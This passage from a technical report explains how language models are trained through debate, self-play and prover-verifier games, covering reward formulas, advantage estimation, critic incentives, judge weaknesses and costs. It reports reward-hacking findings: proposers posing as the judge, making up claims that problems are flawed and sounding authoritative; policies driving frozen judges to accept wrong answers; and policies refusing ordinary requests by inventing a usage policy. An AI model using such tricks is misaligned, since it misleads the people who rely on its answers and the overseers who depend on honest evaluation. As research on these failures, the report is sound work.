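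Kenton and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the proposer rebut the critic. A rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs with their ordinary judge. But their weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering, clearly did best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate under the weakened judge as it did under the ordinary judge with just a critique. A plausible explanation is that the ordinary judge could check the critic's objections without help, while the weakened judge needed the proposer to answer them.

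The proposer learned to write in capitals and make accusations against the critic in its rebuttals, although the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends, so training also reinforces good defenses of wrong answers. Some protocols use extra turns to break an argument into parts small enough for the judge to check.

### The constant-sum reward

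Kenton and colleagues give the proposer a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes that accept its answer, and give the critic 1 − r. The rewards add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum rather than zero-sum, but this doesn't change which strategies are best. They also subtract a penalty when a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit.

The reward affected the critics' behavior more than their instructions did. One critic was described in its prompt as an "Honest Broker" and instructed to confirm correct solutions. Another was instructed to give the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both attacked whatever the proposer wrote and picked at ambiguities in the problem.

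Averaging the votes can give a losing debater less reason to bluff than giving the whole reward to the side with the majority. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is losing a win-or-lose game has a reason to gamble, and that lying is one way to do so. Suppose an honest argument always gets a debater three of eight votes, while a bluff gets six votes a quarter of the time and none otherwise. If the majority side gets the whole reward, the debater receives 0 for the honest argument and an average of 0.25 for the bluff. With averaged votes, the debater receives 0.375 for the honest argument and an average of about 0.19 for the bluff.

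### What the proposer learns

To see what this reward teaches, suppose that a share p of the proposer's answers is correct. The judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The proposer's average reward is then:

Expected reward = pa + (1 − p)b

If the proposer solves more problems while a and b stay the same, each wrong answer that becomes correct raises its chance of acceptance from b to a. The gain from being correct is therefore a − b. Judge accuracy is a different quantity, pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), and the two can come apart. As an illustration, take p = 0.7 and suppose that a critic makes the judge much harsher:

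| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (a) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Gain from being correct (a − b) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The judge now rejects most correct answers, and its accuracy is not much better than chance. But it also rejects nearly all wrong answers, so the proposer still has three quarters of its original incentive to be right. The proposer can therefore keep getting more accurate even as the judge gets worse.

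It also supports the use of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to track the judge. If q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then:

MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

The MCC is therefore positive exactly when correct answers earn more than wrong ones. In the illustration it falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) base a theory of learning from unreliable rewards on a − b. The theory predicts that accuracy rises toward 100% if a − b is positive and falls toward zero if it is negative, and that the size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. The boundary between runs that improved and runs that got worse was around a − b = 0, as predicted.

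This is reassuring if the judge's mistakes are random, but less so if the policy can learn to exploit them. The prediction of eventual success depends on a − b staying positive, and Rad and colleagues note that both rates can change during training.

### How style spoils the signal

A proposer can also raise its reward by changing a and b. For small changes:

Change in reward = (a − b) × change in p + p × change in a + (1 − p) × change in b

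The proposer can increase its reward by solving more problems, making its correct solutions easier to recognize, or making its wrong answers more convincing.

With the illustration's values from before the critic (p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5), a more confident style that raises b to 0.8 increases the average reward by 0.09. To gain as much by solving more problems, the proposer would have to go from 70% correct to 92.5%, which is probably much harder than sounding confident. The new style also cuts a − b from 0.4 to 0.1, so further gains in accuracy raise the reward less. If a trick raises b above a, training makes the proposer less accurate.

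In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the proposer learned several such tricks. It wrote comments as if it were the judge, used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. These tricks were associated with high rewards for wrong answers. Averaging eight votes doesn't prevent this, because a trick that fools the judge once will usually fool it again.

This is another reason to leave out problems that the model never solves. Every attempt at them is wrong, so the judge can reward one over another only for being more persuasive. Rad and colleagues also find that this kind of training can't strengthen correct solutions that the model never produces.

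The critic is meant to lower b, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, a critic lowered this rate by 7.3 to 10 points compared with consultancy and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. The gain from being correct therefore grew by about as much. But these debaters were untrained, and the constant-sum reward also gives the critic an incentive to lower a, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers. With p = 0.7, lowering a by ten points raises the critic's expected reward by 0.07, while lowering b by ten points raises it by only 0.03. As the proposer improves, the critic has fewer mistakes to find and more to gain from attacking correct answers.

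It is debatable which kind of error does more harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is worse because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting correct ones only withholds reward. The formula doesn't support this as long as a and b are fixed, since each extra percentage point of either error reduces a − b by the same amount. In the model of Rad and colleagues, false rejections are the greater obstacle late in training, when most answers are correct. But Elasky and colleagues are right to worry more about false acceptances if the policy can learn what wrongly accepted answers have in common and produce more of them. False acceptances are also the likelier problem with AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes language-model judges as prone to crediting wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers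 tend to reject correct ones.

### Rewarding cooperation

Other projects train models for cooperative discussion. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for helping each other reach the right answer. The agents revise their answers over several turns, and a separate verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Unlike the judge in debate training, the verifier was trained on questions with known answers.

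An agent's reward depends on what happens after it speaks. If V is the verifier's score for its answer, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the average scores of all the agents one turn later, two turns later and so on, then:

Reward = (V + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns in the reward. An agent can therefore earn some reward for a wrong answer that leads the others to a right one. Park and colleagues also tried bonuses for moving from a wrong answer to a right one, or for persuading the majority to do so, and penalties for the reverse. These improved the results only modestly.

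They trained small models, mainly the 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, and then had three copies discuss a question for three turns. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third. Agents trained on a different task, judging whether one statement follows from another, improved from 67.7% to 72.0%. Agents trained on GSM8K improved from 48.2% to 50.7% on the statement task, while untrained ones fell to 46.8%. Imitation was much less effective, and third-turn accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 11.4 points after fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best discussions between untrained models.

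The agents learned how to discuss, but the model didn't get better at answering GSM8K questions alone. It scored 60.9% before training and between 60.4% and 61.1% afterwards, so a developer who plans to keep only the proposer's first answer would not benefit. Training also requires questions with known answers, although a verifier might still be useful on related questions that nobody has answered.

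*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a judge nor known answers. In its method, MACA, three copies of a model discuss a question, and the answer most of them give at the end counts as correct. Training then makes responses that agree with the majority more likely and, in most versions, dissenting ones less likely.

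For Llama-8B on MATH, the best version raised the accuracy of the group's majority answer from 32.8% to 59.7%, and that of a single copy answering alone from 22.9% to 46.0%. Using the majority's answers as labels worked about as well as using the true ones. With a simple reward for matching the label, the group reached 44.8% on MATH with majority labels and 48.6% with true labels, and on GSM8K it reached 84.2% and 83.2%. Discussion also seems to have helped, since in six of eight comparisons, training on the majority answer after discussion beat both methods that used a vote without discussion.

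Some of this improvement comes from the models finishing more of their answers. The models had 256 tokens per response, and before training, 13.8% of GSM8K responses from the smallest model, Qwen-2B, contained no answer that the script could read. Training cut this to 0.6%. But Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the token limit, so finishing more answers can't be the whole explanation.

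The a − b formula also shows that agreement fails as a reward when the majority is wrong. When the majority is right, every correct answer is rewarded and no wrong answer is, so a − b is 1. When the majority is wrong, only the popular mistake is rewarded. The method therefore needs a model whose copies give the correct answer more often than they agree on the same wrong one. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that it requires a reasonably competent model and may amplify existing biases. A copy gets no reward for objecting to a mistake the others share, whereas a critic in a debate would be rewarded for pointing it out.

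## How a debate becomes a weight update

To use a single reward to update a language model's billions of weights, developers first have to compare it with the rewards of other outputs that the model produced in the same situation. Training is online when the current version of the model writes these outputs, so each update changes the debates that come next. An earlier method, a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), instead trains the model on pairs of better and worse speeches.

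### One training step

A step of online training on debates goes roughly like this:

1. The developers draw a batch of questions.
2. The current model generates several debates on each question and plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.
3. The judge votes on each transcript. A script turns the votes into rewards and subtracts any penalties.
4. The script subtracts the average reward of comparable outputs from each output's reward. The difference is the output's advantage.
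5. The training software uses the advantages to change the debaters' weights. The judge's weights stay the same. The next step starts with new debates.

Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm for the weight update. Published algorithms mostly build on the policy gradient:

Gradient = average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is everything the model has read (its role, the question and the debate so far), y is the speech it wrote, and π(y | x) is the probability it gave that speech. A(y) is the speech's advantage. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The software moves the weights a short way along the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. This makes a speech more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

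The log-probability of a speech is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the simplest version every token in a speech gets the same advantage. If a critique wins with one good counterexample and three sentences of padding, the update makes the padding more likely too. Training can separate the effect of the counterexample from that of the padding only over many critiques, some with padding and some without.

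The software that generates the debates and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Importance Sampling*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation for its training service Tinker, corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the model in training and q is its probability under the sampler. If p is 10% higher than q, the advantage is multiplied by 1.1.

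### Eight debates on one question

In an invented example, the model holds eight debates on the earlier question of how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The right answer is 33, and a common mistake gives 37. Each debate has one solution, one critique and eight votes from the judge.

| Debate | Answer | Votes to accept | Proposer's reward | Proposer's advantage | Critic's reward | Critic's advantage |
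|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 8 | 1.000 | +0.250 | 0.000 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 33 | 8 | 1.000 | +0.250 | 0.000 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 33 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 33 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 33 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 33 | 4 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.500 | +0.250 |
| 7 | 37 | 5 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 8 | 37 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.625 | +0.375 |

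The average reward is 0.75 for the proposer and 0.25 for the critic. Both wrong solutions have negative advantages, even though the judge accepted one by five votes to three. In debate 6, the critic's bluff wins half the votes, so the update reinforces the bluff and discourages a correct solution.

To see the weight change, replace the language model with a toy model that has a single weight w and answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 1.099 this probability is 75%, the same as the share of correct answers in the table. The term ∇ log π is then 0.25 for a correct answer and −0.75 for a wrong one. The advantages of the correct solutions add up to 0.5 and those of the wrong ones to −0.5, so:

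Gradient = [0.5 × 0.25 + (−0.5) × (−0.75)] / 8 = 0.0625

With a learning rate of 1, w rises to 1.161 and the chance of a correct answer rises to 76.2%. The formula p(1 − p)(a − b) gives the same gradient, where p is the chance of a correct answer and a and b are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, here 83.3% and 50%. So even with a good judge, learning is slow when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong.

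If all eight solutions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from the question. This would happen more often with a single vote per debate, because the only possible rewards would be 0 and 1. A single vote would also make the reward noisier. For a solution that the judge accepts 75% of the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.43 with one vote and 0.15 with the average of eight, if the votes are independent. Eight votes on each of the eight debates require 64 judgments, which take less compute when the judge is a small model.

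### Separate averages for proposer and critic

If all sixteen rewards were averaged together, the average would always be 0.5, however easy the question is, because the two rewards in each debate add up to 1. In the example, the wrong solution in debate 7 would get an advantage of +0.125. The critique that opposed it would get −0.125, although it did better than most critiques. The update would make most of what the proposer wrote more likely and most of what the critic wrote less likely, simply because the proposer usually wins.

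Over many samples these errors cancel out, since subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average update. In a constant-sum game, a shared average therefore makes the gradients noisier but doesn't bias them, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on training social agents through self-play, claims that it does. In the example, the average squared advantage is 0.109 with the shared average and 0.047 with separate ones, so the updates would be about 2.3 times as noisy by that measure.

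There is good evidence that this noise can ruin training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. With no average subtracted, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Subtracting a joint average for both players would do the same, because that average is zero in a zero-sum game. With a separate average subtracted for each role, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

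They used a moving average of past rewards, updated after every game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

R is the latest reward for that role in that game, b is the running average, and α sets how slowly old rewards fade. A running average works for tic-tac-toe, where every game starts from the same position. Debate questions differ in difficulty, so a running average over many questions would give even a good attempt at a hard question a negative advantage. Comparing attempts at the same question avoids this. The concurrent project on MATH grouped debates by question and then by role, and its small trials suggested that separating the roles helped.

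Many algorithms also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show how this can go wrong when several cooperating agents share one average. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards, and μₖ and σₖ are those of agent k, the squared size of that agent's gradient is roughly proportional to:

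(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

An agent whose rewards are far from the overall mean can therefore get sudden, very large updates. Giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation largely removed these spikes and improved average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to debate. When there are equal numbers of solutions and critiques, and their rewards mirror each other, the ratio is always exactly 1, so the formula predicts no spikes. But in the eight debates above, 57% of that total comes from the gap between the roles' averages, a gap that gives no information about which speeches were good. *MARSHAL* (2025), another project on self-play in games, also computes advantages separately for each role because a shared average can hide what each role should learn.

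### Giving credit to the right speech

Even with separate averages, a critic's advantage depends heavily on which solution it critiques, because each of the eight critiques in the table responded to a different solution. A mediocre critique of a wrong answer can easily earn a higher reward than a careful critique of a correct one.

Kenton and colleagues deal with this with a scheme they call prefix-then-diverge. For each question, the software picks one turn uniformly at random. The model generates the debate up to that turn once, then writes several different speeches for the chosen turn. Each version continues separately to a verdict, with every later turn sampled once. Only the speeches at the chosen turn contribute to the gradient.

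Suppose the software picks the critic's turn and the fixed solution is the wrong answer 37. All eight critiques now respond to the same solution, so the critic gets credit for what it wrote rather than for the solution it was given. Three critiques point out that the solution counts 12 twice and receive rewards of 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625. Three complain vaguely about the overlap and receive 0.25 each, and two concede and receive 0. The average reward is 0.375, so the critiques that identify the double counting get advantages of +0.5, +0.375 and +0.25, the vague complaints get −0.125 each, and the concessions get −0.375 each.

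If the fixed solution is correct, the same comparison favors the critique that best misleads the judge into rejecting it. This incentive comes from rewarding the critic for rejections, but the scheme's more accurate credit assignment makes it easier to learn from.

The proposer's first turn benefits less because its group consists of eight solutions to one question, each followed by its own critique, as in the table. A solution can still lose reward because its critique was unusually good or lucky.

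Prefix-then-diverge also generates more text for each speech it trains on. With groups of eight and a protocol of one solution and one critique, a proposer group needs eight solutions and eight critiques, while a critic group needs one solution and eight critiques. The average is 12.5 speeches for every eight that contribute to the gradient. The concurrent MATH project instead generated eight complete debates per question and used every speech from both players, but this meant comparing critiques of different solutions. Adding a rebuttal by the proposer raises the prefix-then-diverge average to 17 speeches for every eight, and only a third of the groups then train the solutions, which are what a developer wants to keep.

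### Shared weights

A developer can train one model for both roles or a separate model for each. Kenton et al. and Liu et al. both used one model, partly because two would take about twice the memory. Using one model also means that the two players improve together.

The two players' updates don't cancel out, even though one player gains what the other loses, because the updates apply to different text. The proposer's update changes the probability of a solution after the proposer's prompt, and the critic's changes the probability of a critique after the critic's prompt. Both updates can succeed if the model learns to respond differently to the two prompts.

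Both roles still use the same weights, and Kenton and colleagues warn that they may interfere with each other's learning. For example, an aggressive writing style that helps the critic could spread to the solutions. Separate weights would prevent that, and would let a developer use a smaller critic or a different learning rate for each role. Feng and colleagues' software supports both arrangements and removes idle models from graphics memory while others run. It requires agents that share weights to use identical training settings, so a developer who wants to slow only the critic's learning needs two models.

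### Hidden reasoning and penalties

In the Google DeepMind runs, the policy reasons at length before each speech in a section that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. A proposer can try a method, find a mistake and start again without showing the judge its failed attempts. A critic can check a suspected flaw before mentioning it. The judge has less to read, and the protocol can limit the length of a critique without limiting how long the critic thinks.

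The reward for hidden reasoning is indirect. In Liu and colleagues' games, the update covers the full response, including the reasoning, but only the move affects the result. Reasoning that leads to winning moves becomes more likely, whether or not it is sound. A model can also stop reasoning altogether, as the collapse in their runs without role averages shows.

A script has to find the end of the reasoning and the final answer, so Kenton and colleagues penalize outputs it can't parse. If the reasoning section has the wrong format, the player gets a reward of −1 in place of everything else it earned. A solution without a clearly marked final answer also gets a negative reward. When a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit, the player loses reward in proportion to the excess.

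A large penalty for one output also changes the advantages of the others in its group. If the solution in debate 8 had been unreadable, its reward would have been −1 instead of 0.375, and the proposer's average would have dropped from 0.75 to about 0.58. The wrong solution in debate 7 would then have had a small positive advantage. This probably matters mostly at the start of training, before the model has learned the format.

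### The lower learning rate

Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate training to keep the two players stable. In ordinary training against a fixed judge, a given solution's expected reward stays the same throughout training. In debate, it also depends on the critic, which changes at every step. After a large update, a player may have adapted to an opponent that has since changed. Smaller updates give each player more time to respond to the other.

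With a quarter of the learning rate, the chance of a correct answer in the toy model would rise from 75% to 75.3% instead of 76.2%. As expected, the debate runs took longer to reach their best accuracy, because the learning rate was lower and only about half of each batch trained the solutions.

The different learning rates also make the comparison with the baseline harder to interpret. A policy that changes more slowly has less chance to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. By a rough estimate, a full debate run moves the weights about as far as the first quarter of an equally long baseline run. A baseline run at the lower rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning. The learning rate is a less obvious explanation for debate's higher peak accuracy, since both methods had reached their peaks.

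### When the win rate stays flat

In most training, a rising reward at least shows that the model is learning something, but in self-play the reward can stay flat whether both players get much better or neither does. Liu and colleagues had their self-play model play against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. A second model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model still improved more on reasoning tests, so it had made real progress despite its flat win rate, while the second model's rise came partly from learning to exploit a single opponent.

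Developers can tell the difference by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and matching them against opponents from other points in the run. The following figures are invented and show how often the proposer wins when both players are improving:

| | Proposer at 20% of training | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% of training | 60% | 66% | not played |
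| Critic at 25% | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| Critic at 30% | not played | 54% | 60% |

Players from the same checkpoint always produce a win rate of 60%, so the training curve would be flat. But later proposers do better against the same critic (along each row), and later critics do better against the same proposer (down each column).

Kenton and colleagues made a heatmap of this kind for a debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched each checkpoint with opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of the run earlier and later. Proposers improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and critics improved against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after that. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems also leveled off about 40% of the way through training, which supports the view that learning had mostly stopped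 by then.

The heatmap showed no clear cycling, in which players keep switching strategies without getting better overall. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new version might beat the one before it but lose to a much older one. If the players had been cycling slowly, comparisons between neighboring checkpoints would have kept showing improvement, and they didn't. However, the heatmap covers only one run, and a cycle that took less than 5% of that run could have gone unnoticed. Matches against much older opponents would be a stronger test.

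The judge decides who wins these matches, so cross-play measures skill at winning debates. A later proposer might beat an earlier critic because it solves more problems or because it has become more persuasive. On mathematics, researchers can tell which by checking the answer key. On tasks without one, cross-play could show that training had stalled, but not whether the earlier progress came from solving more problems or from persuasion.

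### What a training run costs

The concurrent MATH project worked out the cost of training Qwen3-30B-A3B on Tinker, which charges by the token. Each step ran eight debates on each of 64 questions, or 512 debates. In the longer of its two protocols, the proposer wrote a solution and a rebuttal, and the critic wrote a critique and a final reply. Each player also reasoned privately once, so a debate had six pieces of text, each limited to 768 tokens.

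| | Tokens per debate | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the debaters read | about 10,000 | about 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Text the debaters write | about 4,500 | about 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Text in the weight update | about 8,000 | about 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is $2.64, which the researchers rounded to about $2.50 a step, or $250 for 100 steps. This covers only the debaters' tokens, not the judge's. Their first estimate also didn't account for the eight debates each question needs, so it was too low by nearly a factor of ten. Comparing four setups with three runs each would cost about $3,000.

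Those prices are out of date. Tinker retired the model in June 2026, and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a similar one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at $0.45 per million tokens read, $1.335 per million written and $1.177 per million trained on. At these prices, the same step would cost about $9.60 and 100 steps about $960, or somewhat less with the discount for repeated input. On Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, a step would cost about $208 and the full run nearly $21,000.

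The 768-token limit also keeps the estimate low. If each player could reason privately for 8,000 tokens, the debaters would write about 19,000 tokens per debate instead of 4,600, and the weight update would process more text too. Models tend to need that much reasoning on harder questions, which also leave more room for debate to help.

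## The choice and training of the judge

Most debate training updates the debaters' weights and keeps the judge frozen. This makes the results easier to interpret, because if the judge changed too, a rising reward could come from either better answers or a more lenient judge. Training the judge would also require answer keys or human verdicts, which are missing or unreliable for the questions debate is meant for. Training it on its own verdicts instead would mostly make it more confident in its existing mistakes.

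The drawback of a frozen judge is that it keeps its weaknesses throughout training. If it overlooks wrong sums in fluent solutions, the policy has many chances to learn to exploit this.

### A fixed target

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how far a policy can exploit a frozen judge when there is no critic. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the answer key. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

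Wang tried twelve pairings of policy and judge. In all eleven pairings with acceptance records, the judge accepted more answers by the end of training, but accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

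As a control, Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one made no detectable gain, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with the answer key, so the judge does seem to have caused the fall to 2%.

Some of the accepted mistakes were quite ordinary. In one solution, the larger policy got every step right until it added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

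In all twelve pairings, the judge was initially better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, accuracy should then have risen as long as the judges' error rates stayed favorable, but they did not. With a cutoff that accepted 80% of correct answers before training, the 1-billion-parameter judge accepted 43% of wrong answers before training and 99% late in training.

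### How judge errors distort the reward

Training compares each output with others like it, so a judge that adds 0.1 to every solution's reward does no harm. Errors do harm when they favor some outputs over others for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Verbosity bias is an example. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but also becomes one point more likely to accept a solution for every 20 extra words. The proposer can then raise its average reward by 0.04 either by solving another 10% of the problems or by adding 80 words to every solution, and adding words is much easier to learn.

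Developers can warn the judge about such tricks. In the runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the proposer might invent one. The proposer still learned to gain reward with authoritative language.

A deferential judge accepts what the debaters write without checking it, so it accepts more wrong answers when there is no critic and may reject more correct ones when a critic always attacks. To find out why judges erred, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts using a questionnaire on whether the judge had worked out the answer itself, relied on the debaters' statements or made up an explanation for a wrong answer it had endorsed. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these differences. Two judges may be equally accurate before training, but the one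 that trusts the debaters is probably easier to mislead than the one that does its own calculations.

Judges can also be poorly calibrated. If a judge is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it rates 75% likely to be correct are correct. An overconfident judge tends to cast all its votes the same way, so it gives a doubtful answer the same reward as a certain one. An underconfident judge might accept correct answers 55% of the time and wrong ones 45% of the time. The average of eight votes then has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so random variation often hides the 0.10 difference between correct and wrong answers.

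Some models are harsher judges than others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), several models audited the same 300 science solutions for shortcuts that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions and Claude 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Adjusting the scores can correct for harshness, and Wang did so using answers from before training. But the correction is only reliable while the policy keeps writing answers similar to those.

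### Tuned judges and reasoning judges

Developers can tune a judge on human verdicts before training the debaters. The self-play experiments on QuALITY, for example, used a tuned GPT-4-Turbo. But a tuned judge learns people's mistakes as well as their good judgment, and the debates it learns from may be very different from those the debaters write later. Developers could collect new verdicts as the debaters change, although this takes a lot of human time.

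A judge that agrees well with human verdicts on a test set may still be a bad source of reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested this with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters. This model scored responses to ordinary user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were then trained as judges on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. After training, both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree.

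Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned more and more reward from those judges, but gpt-oss-120b eventually gave these policies lower scores. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, even on new requests.

The policies got high scores by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. The researchers discovered this when they read the outputs. One policy, which started as Llama-3.1-8B and trained with a judge of only 4 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This happened even though the researchers had already added a rule to the judges' prompt against outputs designed to get high scores.

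This weakens the case for using a stronger, held-out judge to detect reward hacking. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may explain why the trick worked on both them and gpt-oss-120b, but it also worked on GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training. The experiment had no critic, which would have had good reason to point out that the usage policy didn't exist.

Still, judges that reasoned for longer produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher. Non-reasoning judges produced lower-scoring policies than reasoning judges even when given a scoring guide written by gpt-oss-120b. However, reasoning judges need a lot of compute. By default, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for up to 120 hours.

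### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to retrain the judge on the answers that fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They called the model that writes solutions the prover and the judge the verifier. Their aim was to make solutions easier to check, because training for correct answers alone had made them harder for people to follow. Training went in rounds:

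1. The researchers split problems with known answers into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
3. The verifier was then frozen while the prover trained by reinforcement learning. A prompt gave the prover either a "helpful" role, in which it had to write convincing correct solutions, or a "sneaky" role, in which it had to write convincing wrong ones.
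4. The new solutions joined the verifier's training mixture. Both models went back to their original weights, and the next round began.

The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the group's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets its margin as a reward if it suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. With invented scores that average 1, the rewards are:

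| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing, so it must learn to write checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

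With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier, and its mistakes went from obvious to subtle. The researchers then trained separate provers only to attack the verifier. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

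Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became better at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original result at about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To address this, they separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver for correctness, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, and it must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator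 receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one.

The honest translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, the translator's reward falls as the verifier rates the rewritten solution as more convincing, which discourages the translator from hiding the solver's mistakes.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their baseline, a version of the older game, reached 22.3%. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the baseline did far worse than the original game and couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Debate training can partly separate solving the problem from writing for the judge by letting the proposer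 reason privately first.

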